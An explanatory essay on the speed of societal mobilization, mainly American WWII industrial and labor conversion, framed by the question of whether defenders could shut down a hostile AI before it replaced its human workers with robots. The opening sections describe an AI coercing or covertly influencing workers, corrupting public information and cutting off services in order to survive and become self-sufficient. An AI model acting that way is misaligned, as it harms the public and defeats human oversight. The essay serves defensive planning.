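# How fast societies mobilize after a surprise threat, and whether that would be fast enough against a hostile AI

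## The question and how response speed is measured

Mobilization is the reorganization of a society's labor and production to meet a threat. Governments halt some activities, workers change jobs, and factories start making products that were in little demand a month earlier. The United States mobilized after Japan attacked the naval base at Pearl Harbor in December 1941, and again, more narrowly, after the terrorist attacks of September 11, 2001. Much of the world mobilized in early 2020, when COVID-19 spread. The speed of such responses now matters to people who plan for a loss of control over artificial intelligence. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) names faster institutional responses and emergency plans prepared in advance as important interventions. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists a historical review of responses to emergencies among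 its open research questions.

Today's AI systems run on chips in data centers, which depend on people to operate power plants, work mines, run chip factories, install cable and make repairs. If an AI system turned out to be hostile and many of these people stopped working for it, it would have to replace them with machines before its equipment failed or someone switched it off. The defenders would have to shut down whatever the AI could still use and produce substitutes for whatever they lost by doing so. The question is which side would finish first.

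The question of whether societies could mobilize fast enough arises only while AI still needs people. AI systems are self-sufficient when they have enough physical infrastructure to maintain and copy themselves without human labor. The idea comes from Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster of AI progress, who proposed a test for it in January 2026 in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence. AI systems pass if they could go on copying themselves indefinitely after every human suddenly died. They would need robots to keep the power on and maintain the buildings, and later to mine quartz, make wafers, etch chips and build new data centers. An AI might have the skill to run a power plant through robots but still fail the test, because it depends on people who haven't handed the plants over to it.

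In a later post on Planned Obsolescence, Cotra measures dependence on humans by how far output would fall if they all left. She writes that output in every major sector today would fall by 100 percent. Tractors, for example, would sit idle. She uses the word "adequacy" for the point at which output would first fall by less than 100 percent because machines could keep some production going on their own.

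Nobody has counted the people behind today's AI. *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a conversation between Cotra and the technology journalist Timothy B. Lee, gives an estimate of tens of millions, which Cotra calls a guess. Cotra thinks AI will more likely than not be self-sufficient within ten years, while Lee sees less than a 10 percent chance of that within twenty.

### Two assumptions

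The question rests on the assumptions that people recognize the AI's hostility and that the AI then loses a large share of the labor it depends on. Both assumptions favor the defenders, so whether the assumptions hold matters little if the defenders would lose anyway, but a great deal if the defenders would win.

Revealed hostility is the point at which governments and the public widely accept that an AI system is acting against them. The definition has to include the public because workers are part of it. A cabinet may secretly know for weeks while power plant crews, unaware, keep coming to work.

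There may never be such a point. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe people losing influence over the economy, culture and the state by small steps as AI takes over human work, without any abrupt takeover. *Divide-and-Conquer Dynamics in AI-Driven Disempowerment* (2023) adds that people may come to depend on AI products before they can mobilize against them. A sudden disaster could also hide the threat. In a scenario from *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024), a pandemic disrupts infrastructure and so weakens the government's ability to detect a rogue AI or respond to it. Officials might then mobilize against the disease and miss the AI.

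Whether a hostile AI would lose human labor is also open to dispute. Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) lists how easily a misaligned system can use human labor among the factors that determine how much power it gets, and notes that social influence, disguised or overt, would help it. Workers who don't know whom they are working for have no reason to quit. The AI could also coerce people. As Cotra tells Lee, once an AI needs only thousands or hundreds of people, a few frightened or willing ones become a serious concern.

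The same plan looks much harder if it requires tens of millions of people. Heninger, in an essay for the research group AI Impacts, argues that an AI would have to win over all the people with the relevant skills, who live in many countries and haven't written down much of what they know. Lee similarly argues that a mine in Chile needs somebody there.

Heninger also says that the graphics chips AI runs on last about five to seven years, so an AI could keep running for some time after losing the workers who make them, whereas a fault in the power supply might stop it the same day. Some people would have good reasons to stay at work, because a walkout that hurts only the AI may not be possible. The plant that supplies a data center often supplies a hospital too, and Clara Collier, who moderated the conversation between Cotra and Lee, found it very hard to separate the chips and energy that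 support AI from the rest of the economy.

### Four measures

Events as different as an air raid and an epidemic become comparable if one times the same four things in each.

| Measure | The clock starts at | The clock stops when |
|---|---|---|
| Recognition lag | the first sign of a threat | decision-makers generally agree that it is one |
| Authorization lag | that agreement | a legal order, budget or command lets people act |
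| Stopping time | the order | the existing activity has halted |
| Production time | the order | output of something new or scarce reaches a stated level |

People sometimes act before they are ordered to, and then the time taken to stop normal activity or produce supplies is measured from when they recognize the threat. *Coronavirus as a test-run for X-risks*, a 2020 essay on the pandemic's lessons for threats to humanity's survival, points out that foot traffic fell steeply before lockdowns began, and fell even where no lockdown followed.

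Recognition lag is the hardest of these to measure, because some early signs that seem clear in hindsight could not have been told from noise at the time. The choice of a "first sign" can therefore add or remove months. Reporting laws may shorten the lag for AI. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) notes that California's Senate Bill 53 includes loss of control among the critical safety incidents that developers of the most advanced systems should identify, respond to and report. But a report to officials does not by itself create general agreement about the threat.

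Authorization lag depends on the kind of threat. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, distinguishes accidental loss of control, such as many AI systems interacting too fast for anyone to oversee, from adversarial loss of control, in which an AI works against its overseers on purpose. For accidents, he recommends circuit breakers, which are automatic shutoffs installed beforehand, like those that suspend stock trading or shut down a nuclear reactor. No one has to authorize the shutoff during the incident, so the lag is close to zero. Against an adversarial AI, he recommends deliberate steps of increasing severity, which need authorization at the national security level.

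A hostile AI therefore falls under the slower procedure, and Gruetzemacher acknowledges that some incidents could unfold faster than people can make decisions. He also expects leaders to order a shutdown more readily if they know the country can withstand it. By that reasoning, a reserve of food or medicine would shorten the authorization lag even without a change in the law.

Response times are misleading without a record of preparation, meaning the plans, laws, factories, contracts and trained people that already existed when the threat was discovered. A factory that delivers its first order in eight weeks may have spent the previous two years preparing.

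The time taken to stop old production and the time taken to reach the required new production should be measured separately. In a hypothetical case, a factory that makes washing machines receives an order on March 1 to make water pumps instead. The last washing machine leaves the line on March 8. Crews spend a month removing the old tooling. The new tooling, which another firm must build, arrives in July. The first pump ships in August, and on December 1 the plant reaches the 2,000 pumps a week that the order called for. Counting from the order, the stopping time is one week and the production time is nine months.

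Conversion means switching a factory and its workforce from one product to another. A single "conversion time" of nine months would not show that the plant made nothing for five of those months. That timing is plausible, since *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), a report for the research group Epoch AI, estimates that fully retooling an American car assembly plant can take 6 to 10 months.

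This difference helps the defenders against a hostile AI, at least at first. Power plant operators can hurt the AI within a stopping time by walking out. Unless the AI can recruit other people, it has to replace the operators with robots, which take production time. The time it needs to do this, its replacement time, therefore depends mostly on manufacturing.

But shutting systems down is not enough for the defenders. Gruetzemacher warns that a loss of digital infrastructure could wreck supply chains, and that a loss of power could cut off life-support equipment. After every shutdown, the defenders also have to replace what was lost, and the time this takes matters. A hostile AI that runs services people rely on could put them in the same position by switching those services off.

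### Doubling time and the annual production multiplier

Production time answers when output reached a given level. To compare how fast output grew, in wartime aircraft plants or in robot factories, one needs a rate. The annual production multiplier is one year's output divided by the output of the year before. Doubling time is the time in which a quantity doubles. If output grows steadily and multiplies by *m* in a year, then after *t* months it has multiplied by *m* to the power *t*/12. Setting that equal to 2 and solving for *t* gives the conversion, where ln is the natural logarithm:

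doubling time in months = 12 × ln 2 / ln(multiplier)

Denain and Rivière put the multiplier for American fighter planes at 1.25 before the demand shock of the Second World War and 2.8 after it. By the formula, the doubling time fell from about 37 months to about 8. A multiplier of 2 gives a doubling time of exactly 12 months. At a multiplier of 1, output is flat and the formula gives no doubling time, because ln(1) is zero.

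The two authors also divide the later multiplier by the earlier one to measure how much a shock accelerated growth, which gives about 2.2 for the planes. This ratio is easy to mistake for a growth rate. The multiplier for American tanks rose from 2.57 to 4.47, a ratio of only 1.7, yet tank production grew faster than plane production after the shock.

A multiplier should be reported with the production time and the actual quantities, because alone it can be undefined or misleading. The pump factory has no multiplier for its first year because its earlier output was zero. A workshop that goes from ten units to a hundred has a multiplier of 10, although the increase is too small to change anybody's prospects. Calendar-year figures also obscure when a response began, since a surge that starts in December barely shows until the next year's total. Assuming steady growth misrepresents the first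 months, because a new factory adds nothing until it opens.

The annual production multiplier tracks yearly output, whereas Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), an analysis of how fast robots could build more robots, defines doubling time by the number of robots in existence. The two measures can grow at different rates. If a factory adds a constant 10,000 robots a year to a fleet of 10,000, and none wear out, the fleet doubles in the first year although output has not grown, and the next doubling takes two years. Fleet and output double at the same rate only after both have grown steadily for a while. The size of the fleet would matter to an AI short of workers, but the historical record consists mostly of yearly output.

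### Why Pearl Harbor, September 11 and COVID-19

In each of these cases a threat became undeniable within hours or weeks, a large society changed what it was doing, and the records are good enough to date the steps. Pearl Harbor mainly shows how fast a society can increase production, September 11 mainly shows how fast it can stop what it is doing, and COVID-19 required both at once. The war in Ukraine and the AI agent incidents of 2026 are more recent, so they help check whether societies still respond at those speeds.

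They vary a good deal in what they can show about an intelligent adversary. Gruetzemacher separates accidents from attacks because an adversary adapts to the response, whereas an accident ends once someone breaks the causal link that drives it.

Pearl Harbor shows how fast an economy can rearm against an enemy that is trying to win, since Japan planned in secret and fought back for years. But Japan was outside the American economy. It did not run the power stations or payrolls, and it could not reach Detroit's factories, which converted without interference. A hostile AI might already be at work inside the plants that the defenders wanted to convert. Denain and Rivière add that wartime cases are unusual because a government can use its authority to redirect entire industries. In a contest with an AI, the defenders would have that advantage for as long as they still controlled the government.

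The September 11 attackers used airliners as weapons, which makes halting air traffic that day a closer match for stopping a system that an enemy is using. But it was a brief test, because the hijackers died that morning and could not adapt to the closing of the airspace or forge instructions to pilots, as an AI might.

The public may not react as strongly to a hostile AI as it did to the attacks, either. *Pandemic apathy* discusses the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's argument that the attacks drew a stronger response than global heating has partly because people could picture a specific villain. Covid had no such villain, and a hostile AI would be a villain of a kind but would have no face for people to picture.

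COVID-19 is a useful case because it affected so many people and so many of them changed their behavior, but it cannot show how defenders fare against deception, since a virus does not plan. *Coronavirus as a test-run for X-risks* describes the first months as weak planning followed by a reaction much stronger than most forecasters had expected. Behavioral scientists advising the British government had been nearly certain that people would not obey a strict lockdown, but compliance was higher than expected.

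According to the essay, this encouraging result holds only if people have reliable information about the current danger, which a capable AI could corrupt, and if the danger grows slowly enough for a late reaction to work. A reader's comment below the essay raises a harder problem. In 2020, self-interest and the public good aligned, because staying home protected the person who did it as well as everyone else. But a technician who walks out of a data center gives up her wage, and the machines keep running unless most of her colleagues leave too.

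## Pearl Harbor: converting factories to war production

Congress declared war on Japan on December 8, 1941, one day after the attack on Pearl Harbor, with a single vote against. Germany and Italy declared war on the United States three days later, and Congress declared war on both the same day. Civilian industry changed more slowly. On January 1, 1942, the government froze sales of new cars. On January 6, President Franklin Roosevelt announced the year's production goals, which included 60,000 aircraft, 45,000 tanks, 20,000 antiaircraft guns and 8 million tons of merchant shipping. On January 16, he created the War Production Board, which had authority over war industry and raw materials, and made Donald Nelson, a former executive at the retailer Sears, its chairman. One of Nelson's first orders stopped civilian car production. The last car left the line on February 10, 65 days after the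 attack.

The car industry came first because it was so large. Gropman (1996), in *Mobilizing U.S. Industry in World War II*, counts more than 500,000 workers making cars and trucks when the country entered the war. The industry used 80 percent of the nation's rubber, 34 percent of its lead and 13 percent of its copper, so ending car production freed scarce materials, workers and factory space. Starting production of tanks and aircraft engines in the factories took far longer than clearing them out, even though the country had been preparing for war since mid-1940.

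### Eighteen months of preparation

Britain and France bought American arms in large quantities from 1939, and Britain kept buying after France surrendered, until its money had almost run out. These orders gave manufacturers early experience of war work, though not always of mass production. In 1940, for example, the Douglas company was building seven versions of one aircraft for seven customers.

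Large American munitions orders followed the German victories in Europe. In the second half of 1940, Congress appropriated $10.5 billion for munitions contracts, about nine times the combined annual spending of the Army and Navy shortly before the war. Chrysler received its first tank order, with a set of blueprints, at about the same time. In March 1941, the Lend-Lease Act allowed Roosevelt to send arms to Britain and other countries without payment, so their demand for arms no longer depended on their ability to pay. Spending on factory construction rose from about $2 billion in 1940 to more than $4 billion in 1941.

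Officials had more trouble cutting civilian production. In July 1941 Leon Henderson, who ran the office for prices and civilian supply, ordered a reduction in car output. The Office of Production Management, which was dominated by industrialists, thought it should have that power, and Roosevelt sided with it in August. The government still agreed that month to cut car production, but the cut didn't take effect until November 30. In October the government stopped nonessential construction and told manufacturers to stop using copper in almost all civilian products. On the day of the attack, Nelson and other officials agreed that their first priority was to convert the car industry completely.

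The War Department's interwar plans mattered less. They called for one powerful agency to run industrial mobilization, but Roosevelt created a series of weak agencies with overlapping duties, beginning in August 1939. About a month after Pearl Harbor, the head of the Office of Production Management was still asking car executives which weapons they could make, according to the journalist Bruce Catton, whom Gropman considers quite biased.

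Preparation nevertheless explains a large share of the later speed. American output of combat munitions, at 1944 prices, was $1.5 billion in 1940, $4.5 billion in 1941 and $20 billion in 1942, according to figures Gropman takes from the economic historian Mark Harrison. Output was already tripling in the year before the country entered the war. If it had only tripled again in 1942, it would have reached $13.5 billion, about two-thirds of actual output. That is probably an upper limit on what the earlier trend can explain, since growth from a tiny base usually slows.

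Counting months gives a lower estimate of how much early preparation contributed. War production peaked in November 1943, 23 months after Pearl Harbor but about 42 months after Roosevelt revived a national defense commission in May 1940, so 43 percent of the buildup period came before the attack. Spending on factory construction gives a similar share. The country spent roughly $14.5 billion from 1940 through 1942, a little over $6 billion of it before the end of 1941. A reasonable estimate is that preparation accounts for about two-fifths of the whole buildup and up to two-thirds of the first year's output. Defenders who ordered their first new factory only after an AI had revealed its hostility would not have this head start.

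They might not need the full 42 months, though, because the country wasted some of the time before Pearl Harbor. Manufacturers hesitated to expand because they feared owning idle plants after the war. At a conference in Washington on February 13, 1942, three days after the last car was built, Nelson told editors of trade magazines that the country had "wasted the golden months" in which it could have enlarged its steel, copper and chemical industries. He wanted the country to use the remaining ten months of the year for production on existing machines (War Production Board, *Converting Industry*, 1942, conference transcript).

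### How a plant changed products

Philip Reed, who ran the Board's industry branches, explained the procedure to the editors. His staff first estimated how much of an industry's normal product the military needed, added a bare minimum for civilians and checked how much of this demand existing stocks could meet. Any capacity not needed to meet the rest was available for war work. If the permitted civilian output was too small to keep every firm solvent, one or two companies might make all of it while the rest converted completely to war work.

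Britain had already learned to assign civilian and war production to separate firms. According to *Conversion* (1942), a booklet from the US Office for Emergency Management, British eyelet makers at first used the same machines to make eyelets for shoes and rivets for war equipment, which was inefficient. Under the new system, two firms might make only rivets while a third made all the eyelets.

The next step was to match machines to weapons. Typewriter factories had the milling and profiling machines needed for small arms, so the Board was preparing to restrict typewriters. Makers of laundry machines had little capacity to spare, because military orders for laundry equipment already equaled their peacetime production. Reed's staff then brought manufacturers together with Army and Navy procurement officers, who described what they needed and showed drawings of it. The first four meetings,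 held the week before the conference, had disappointed Reed.

The armed services, not the Board, signed the contracts. They found it quickest to give more work to companies that already had contracts. In March Nelson directed that contracts be negotiated without competitive bidding, which saved much time. Most contracts covered a firm's costs and paid it a fee, usually about 5 percent. A manufacturer could therefore take on an unfamiliar product without much risk of a loss, but, as Gropman observes, it had little incentive to hold costs down.

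The next problem was tooling. The Office for Emergency Management estimated that a quarter of the car industry's facilities were already making military trucks, jeeps and similar vehicles. Another quarter consisted of machinery too specialized for any war work. The remaining half needed extensive retooling and additional machines from elsewhere before it could start production. British carmakers had an easier time. They made fewer cars in less standardized models, so they had bought fewer of the single-purpose machines that made Detroit efficient at building cars but hindered its switch to other products.

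New machine tools were scarce, and war plants had already claimed nearly all the critical types. Reed's staff therefore looked for usable sets of tools in industries that were closing down for lack of materials. He wanted each company to submit a conversion schedule with the earliest date it could start, and experts to check that date. If there was a gap before war work began, the company could keep its workers by using up its inventories on civilian goods.

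George Mulligan, of the Board's conversion unit, said that carmakers built their first tanks largely in their own tool rooms while they rearranged the rest of the plant for volume production. The date of a factory's first tank is therefore a poor guide to how long it took to reach volume production.

Few companies could make a complete weapon themselves. A tank had more than 30,000 parts, and the firm that assembled it relied on hundreds of other companies. A manufacturer of heat regulators led a group of more than 20 subcontractors that made tank periscopes. A firm that had produced corn crushers made metal parts for tank tracks. Eight makers of gas stoves pooled their plants to build large rudders and tail surfaces for aircraft, because none of them could fill the order alone. According to the Office for Emergency Management, one motor company with a contract for 20-millimeter guns did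 only 7 percent of the work itself, and an axle company raised its output to four or five times the previous level with hardly any new equipment.

Small firms sometimes changed the product to suit their machines. A manufacturer that stamped out a million metal handbag frames a week wanted to make a device for loading a rapid-fire gun. The Army's design required a casting that had to be milled and ground, and the company had no machines to do either. It redesigned the device in pressed steel, at half the weight, and the new version passed its test at the Army's proving ground in Aberdeen, Maryland.

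Subcontracting required extra equipment and work. British firms making the same part needed duplicate tools and gauges, and transport, supervision and inspection raised the price of some finished products by 10 percent. In America, the first companies to master the production of a weapon had to teach the others, and some asked whether they were supposed to train competitors or produce.

The conference is better evidence of what plants could convert to than of how quickly they converted. Officials chose the examples to encourage reluctant manufacturers, left the companies unnamed and gave almost no dates or quantities. One of the few durations they gave was the three to six weeks a skilled welder from the car industry needed to qualify for work on stainless steel. Nelson thought the best immediate way to get more weapons was to add second and third shifts at plants that had already tooled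 up.

### Output from 1940 to 1944

The production tables in the War Production Board's final report, reprinted by Gropman, show how output grew. The first row covers 18 months. The ships are those built for the Maritime Commission, which ran the merchant shipbuilding program.

| Period | Military aircraft | Airframe weight (million pounds) | Tanks | Merchant ships |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 1940 to December 1941 | 23,240 | 95 | 4,203 | 136 |
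| 1942 | 47,836 | 276 | 23,884 | 760 |
| 1943 | 85,898 | 655 | 29,497 | 1,949 |
| 1944 | 96,318 | 962 | 17,565 | 1,786 |

Average US aircraft production rose from about 1,300 a month before the end of 1941 to 4,000 a month in 1942 and 8,000 a month in 1944. Tank production rose from about 230 a month to 2,000 a month in 1942, compared with 309 tanks in all of 1940. It fell in 1944, when the military was cutting many of its orders.

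American industry only partly met Roosevelt's production goals for 1942. Shipyards delivered about 8.1 million tons of merchant ships, slightly more than he had asked for. Aircraft plants reached 80 percent of their target and tank plants 53 percent. Production of combat aircraft fell further short than aircraft production overall. Roosevelt had wanted 45,000 of the 60,000 planes to be combat types, and the factories built about 25,000 of those. Many of the other planes they built were trainers and transports.

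Counting aircraft can also understate growth in production. Between 1943 and 1944 the number of aircraft built rose by 12 percent, but their total airframe weight rose by 47 percent as factories turned to heavier models. From 1942 to 1943 the doubling time was about 14 months by number and 10 months by weight. Anyone who applies wartime growth rates to robots has to decide which kind of measure to use.

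Shipyards are the clearest example of production getting faster. A Liberty ship, the standard wartime freighter, took 105 days to build in July 1942. Less than a year later it took just over 50 days, and by the end of the war it took 40. In the First World War, a ship two-thirds the size had taken ten months.

Willow Run, a Ford plant near Detroit, shows how long the largest projects took. Ford broke ground in the spring of 1941, about eight months before Pearl Harbor, on a factory meant to build B-24 heavy bombers using car assembly-line methods. The plant produced its first complete bombers in the autumn of 1942. Ford had invested in hard steel dies that suited a fixed design, but the Army kept changing the aircraft, and the plant struggled to find and keep enough workers. It did not reach its intended rate of about one bomber an hour until the spring of 1944, three years after groundbreaking.

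National production of four-engine bombers of this class followed a similar curve, from 2,576 in 1942 to 9,393 in 1943 and 14,884 in 1944. If a plant on the scale of Willow Run had been started the day after the attack and progressed at the same pace, it would have delivered its first aircraft in mid-1943 and reached full production near the end of 1944. The existing aircraft companies and the converted plants had to supply the bombers until then.

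### What slowed production

Factories competed for the same metals, and for a long time nobody had a reliable account of how much they needed. The Army and Navy Munitions Board estimated that an army of 4 million would need 25,000 tons of copper in the first two years of war. The real figure was close to a million tons. Copper went into cartridges, shells and wire, and by early 1942 it was among the scarcest materials in the country. The government nearly shut down gold mining so that miners would move to copper, and the Army released 2,800 soldiers to work in the copper mines.

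Aircraft production required aluminum, and making enough of it required new plants. In 1938 a single American company produced all of the country's primary aluminum, with a capacity of 300 million pounds a year. Output reached 1.8 billion pounds in 1943, after the government paid for a large construction program. Steelmakers started from a much larger base and had raised production by 44 percent by January 1943, but steel was also still in short supply.

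Officials halted most power plant construction in 1942 because they decided that the people who knew how to build the plants were needed more urgently in munitions. Electricity could have become another bottleneck, but officials combined the country's public and private systems into large operating pools, which made better use of existing equipment and saved years of construction. Generating capacity grew by only 26 percent between 1939 and 1944, yet the country never had to restrict electricity use for lack of supply.

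The priority system for scarce materials worked badly. Officials rated important military orders A-1, but soon so many orders had that rating that officials introduced A-1-A, and then a scale running down to A-1-J. When too many orders had the top ratings on that scale, officials added an AA band above it, and eventually the system broke down. A high rating moved a factory up the queue but didn't ensure that there would be enough metal left when its turn came.

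Poor priorities also led to the wrong plants being converted. Locomotive works switched to tanks although the war effort needed locomotives more, and truck plants took on aircraft work, which contributed to a later truck shortage. According to the historian Alan Milward, whom Gropman cites, the government helped build factories that could never have obtained the raw materials for their planned output. These factories used up steel and labor without adding to production.

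This problem led to the feasibility dispute of 1942. Economists working for the War Production Board's planning committee, notably Simon Kuznets, compared the military's program with what the economy could supply. They concluded that the goals were too high and that pursuing them all at once would reduce the output of finished weapons, because materials would be tied up in projects that lacked some essential component. General Brehon Somervell, who ran the Army's supply organization, rejected their analysis, but that autumn the Joint Chiefs of Staff cut the 1943 program from about $93 billion to about $80 billion.

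High targets were defensible because they pushed manufacturers who might otherwise have aimed too low, and because civilian planners sometimes misjudged how much the economy could sustain. When the president announced a peak military strength of 10.8 million, Nelson doubted that industry could equip so many people. The services later added more than a million to that figure and, Gropman says, were well supplied. Kuznets's argument was stronger for programs that depended on a particular metal, such as copper, because manufacturers could not use more than had been mined.

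The Controlled Materials Plan, which the Board announced on November 2, 1942, dealt with the shortage by allocating steel, copper and aluminum. Each quarter, subcontractors told the companies they supplied how much of each metal went into one unit of their product. Those companies passed the figures up the chain until the prime contractor had a total for the finished weapon, which it reported to the Army, Navy or other agency that had placed the order. The agencies sent their requirements to the Board, which compared them with expected supplies and gave each agency a share. The agencies divided their shares among prime contractors, who kept what they needed and passed the rest down the chain.

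A firm with an allotment could buy its metal regardless of its old priority rating, and the Board could stop an unrealistic program early by withholding metal. The plan distributed materials well, but it took many thousands of people to run. It started in the second quarter of 1943 and took full effect in the third, only months before war production peaked. It cannot have caused the growth of 1942, when output more than quadrupled under the previous system.

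Authority also remained divided. Nelson left the buying of weapons to the Army and Navy, which often disregarded his agency, and Roosevelt did not reliably support him. Roosevelt did not create an Office of War Mobilization, with a director who could settle such disputes in his name, until May 1943. Gropman argues that better organization would have produced more munitions sooner. He is probably right, but nobody can say how much difference it would have made, since Nelson would have faced serious resistance if he had tried to take over military procurement during the war.

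### Synthetic rubber

Japan's conquests in Southeast Asia cut the United States off from most of its natural rubber. Imports fell from 265,000 tons in the last quarter of 1941 to 11,500 in the third quarter of 1942. Civilians alone had been using about 500,000 tons a year. Chemists knew how to make a substitute, but American plants produced only about 8,400 tons of it in 1941.

Output of synthetic rubber grew 2.7-fold in 1942, to about 22,500 tons, then 10.3-fold in 1943, to 232,000 tons, and 3.3-fold in 1944, to 763,000 tons. Growth was slowest in 1942 because most of the new plants were still under construction. Once they opened, production grew more than elevenfold in nine months, from 10,500 tons in the first quarter of 1943 to 121,500 in the fourth. In the first quarter of 1944, a little more than two years after the attack, it passed the prewar rate of civilian rubber use.

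Until then the country had to rely on its stocks and the natural rubber that still arrived. The end of car production removed the largest peacetime use of rubber. Imports in 1940 and 1941 had also been well above civilian consumption, which left some rubber in reserve. The government still had to ration tires and persuade people to drive less. When Nelson decided to make synthetic rubber available for civilian cars, trucks and buses, the Army fed stories to the press that he was endangering military operations. But many workers could not have reached the war plants without those vehicles.

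Rubber is the closest wartime example of a society replacing an essential material that an enemy had suddenly cut off. Production grew very fast at the end, but the country would have been in serious trouble if it hadn't had enough rubber to last the first two years.

### A miracle, a cost or a lesson

The common description of American production as a miracle dates from the war. At a dinner in Tehran in 1943, Joseph Stalin praised the United States for being able to build 8,000 to 10,000 aircraft a month, compared with at most 3,000 in the Soviet Union. Gropman accepts that American output was decisive but denies that it was miraculous. The United States had abundant raw materials, a large skilled workforce and millions of unemployed people. Two oceans protected its factories from bombing.

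He also points out that industrial production grew by 45 percent from 1941 to 1944, only a little more than the 38 percent it gained from 1921 to 1924. In his view the weapons came mainly from converting factories and from government spending on new ones, since war's share of national output rose from less than 2 percent in 1939 to 40 percent in 1944. The comparison with the 1920s makes wartime growth look somewhat less impressive than it was, because 1921 was a deep recession and much of the growth that followed was recovery. But he is still right on the main point, that munitions output could multiply by nine between 1941 and 1944 while total production grew far less, because the country stopped making other things.

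In *The Economic Consequences of U.S. Mobilization for the Second World War* (2022), Alexander Field finds that manufacturing productivity, measured as output for a given combination of labor and capital, fell during the war. Companies had to switch from familiar products to unfamiliar ones, shortages interrupted their work, and many hoarded scarce inputs. On this view, mobilization used labor and capital inefficiently even where it succeeded, and the country's later prosperity came more from progress made before the war than from mobilization.

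Ethan Ilzetzki's *Learning by Necessity* (2024) reaches a more favorable result using records from wartime aircraft plants. When demand for a plant's aircraft surged, its productivity rose, with the largest gains in plants already short of capacity. Because these plants could not simply expand, they improved their methods, outsourced more work and reduced absenteeism.

Field and Ilzetzki can both be right, because Field's figures for manufacturing as a whole include the disruption of changing products, while Ilzetzki compares plants that were already building aircraft. The falling construction time for Liberty ships fits Ilzetzki's account, and the half-useful factories of 1942 fit Field's. For a society racing against an enemy, lower productivity may be acceptable if the weapons arrive by a certain date. Learning helps less at the beginning, because it starts only once a production line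 is running.

### The case on the four measures

Congress recognized the threat within a day of the attack on Pearl Harbor, but Americans had been arguing over whether it concerned them since war broke out in Europe more than two years earlier. The production times below are also shorter because of the factories, contracts and laws of 1940 and 1941.

| Measure | Value for Pearl Harbor |
|---|---|
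| Recognition lag | 1 day from the attack; about 27 months from the outbreak of war in Europe |
| Authorization lag | none for the declaration of war; 39 days for the War Production Board |
| Stopping time | at most 25 days from the Board's creation to the last civilian car |
| Production time | about 12 months to deliver 8 million tons of shipping; 22 months from the January 1942 goals to peak war production; just over 2 years from the attack for synthetic rubber to match prewar civilian use |

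## Pearl Harbor: moving workers into war jobs

War factories had to find millions of new workers while the armed forces were taking millions of young men. The forces averaged about 0.5 million people in 1940, 1.6 million in 1941, 3.7 million in 1942, 9 million in 1943 and 11.4 million in 1944. These averages are munitions output divided by output per member of the forces, both from tables in Gropman. Even so, worker shortages held production back less than shortages of copper or machine tools. *Mobilizing Labor*, a chapter of the Bureau of the Budget's history of the wartime government, dates the first acute labor shortages to 1943, and only in a few areas.

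### Where the workers came from

The Depression had left a large reserve of unemployed workers, about 9 million in mid-1940, or roughly one in six people who had a job or wanted one. Unemployment fell to about 4 million by December 1941 and to 780,000 by September 1943. *Allocating Labor Supply*, a later chapter of the same history, describes the 1943 figure as about as low as unemployment could go.

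Over the same period, the number of people at work or in uniform rose from about 45 million to 51.6 million in December 1941 and 61.3 million in December 1943. Falling unemployment accounts for half of this increase of 16 million, and most of the rest came from people who had not been in the labor force before.

Most of those newcomers were women. The number of women working or looking for work rose from 13.8 million in July 1940 to 18.7 million in July 1943. Nearly all the increase came after Pearl Harbor, since fewer women were in the labor force in December 1941 than a year earlier. By 1943 women made up a third of the workforce in aircraft plants and 38 percent at Willow Run, Ford's bomber factory. Some factories offered child care and help with housing to attract them.

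Many of these jobs opened when men left to serve. *Women, War, and Wages*, by Acemoglu, Autor and Lyle, compares states where the share of eligible men who served ranged from 41 to 54 percent. After the war, women worked substantially more in the states that had sent more men, a pattern that did not exist in 1940.

Teenagers also took jobs in large numbers, and some older people postponed retirement or came back from it. People who already had jobs worked longer hours. The average week in manufacturing rose from 37.3 hours in May 1940 to 45.3 in May 1943, which added as much labor as hiring one more person for every five already there.

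Workers also had to move to where the factories were. Many came from farms and small towns, including many Black and white Southerners who went to the industrial cities of the North and the Pacific coast. By early 1942 some of the places they moved to had run out of housing and transport. In November 1942 Congress made it harder to recruit from farms by requiring draft boards to defer essential farm workers for as long as they stayed in farming. By September 1943 the boards had deferred about 2.1 million of them, compared with 1.5 million workers in all other industries.

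Many workers came from civilian industries that the government had restricted. The government did this mainly to save materials, so freeing workers was a side effect, and nobody timed it to match the opening of war jobs.

Detroit was affected first. When civilian car production ended, carmakers laid off many of their employees while crews retooled the plants. If the three-quarters of the industry not already making military vehicles had stood idle, some 375,000 people would have been out of work. The actual number was probably lower, because some firms kept people on to use up civilian parts and some workers found jobs at war plants that were already running. But carmakers laid off workers faster than war plants could hire them, so the city had unemployed machinists while the country urgently needed tanks.

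### The draft and the volunteers

Roosevelt signed the country's first peacetime draft into law on September 16, 1940, almost fifteen months before the attack. By December 7, 1941, some 6,500 local boards had registered 17 million men and inducted more than a million. On December 20, Congress expanded this working system by widening the range of eligible ages and extending the term of service from one year to the length of the war plus six months. By 1943 the draft was taking about 400,000 men a month.

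Volunteering for the Army rose immediately after the attack. In *Racial Discrimination and the Social Contract*, Qian and Tabellini (2025) used the Army's induction cards to compare the eight weeks before the attack with the eight weeks after. The average weekly number of volunteers per 100,000 eligible men rose from 13 to 46 among white men and from almost zero to 9 among Black men.

Black Americans were asked to defend a country that denied most Black Southerners the vote and segregated Black soldiers in the Army. The increase in Black volunteering was 66 percent larger in a county with relatively little discrimination (the 25th percentile) than in one with a great deal (the 75th). The Army sometimes turned Black volunteers away, which could have produced the same pattern, so Qian and Tabellini also checked draft rates. They found that discrimination in a man's home county had no detectable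 effect on Black draft rates, which suggests that it discouraged men from volunteering and did not simply make the Army less willing to accept them.

The surge in volunteers was small compared with the later draft. About 111,000 men in the study volunteered for the Army over the sixteen weeks, a little more than a quarter of the number drafted in one month of 1943. The comparison leaves out the Navy, which relied entirely on volunteers until early 1943.

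Volunteering also took people from jobs where the country needed them more, since a skilled worker in a war plant could enlist whenever he liked. Roosevelt ended voluntary enlistment on December 5, 1942.

The draft influenced even men who never served, because a job in an essential industry could help them get a deferment. On February 1, 1943, officials published a list of occupations, mostly in luxury manufacturing and services, that men of draft age had to leave by April 1 or become eligible for the draft even if they had families. Officials planned to lengthen the list to push more fathers into war work. Congress objected strongly, and officials never added any occupations and withdrew the order that December.

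### The War Manpower Commission

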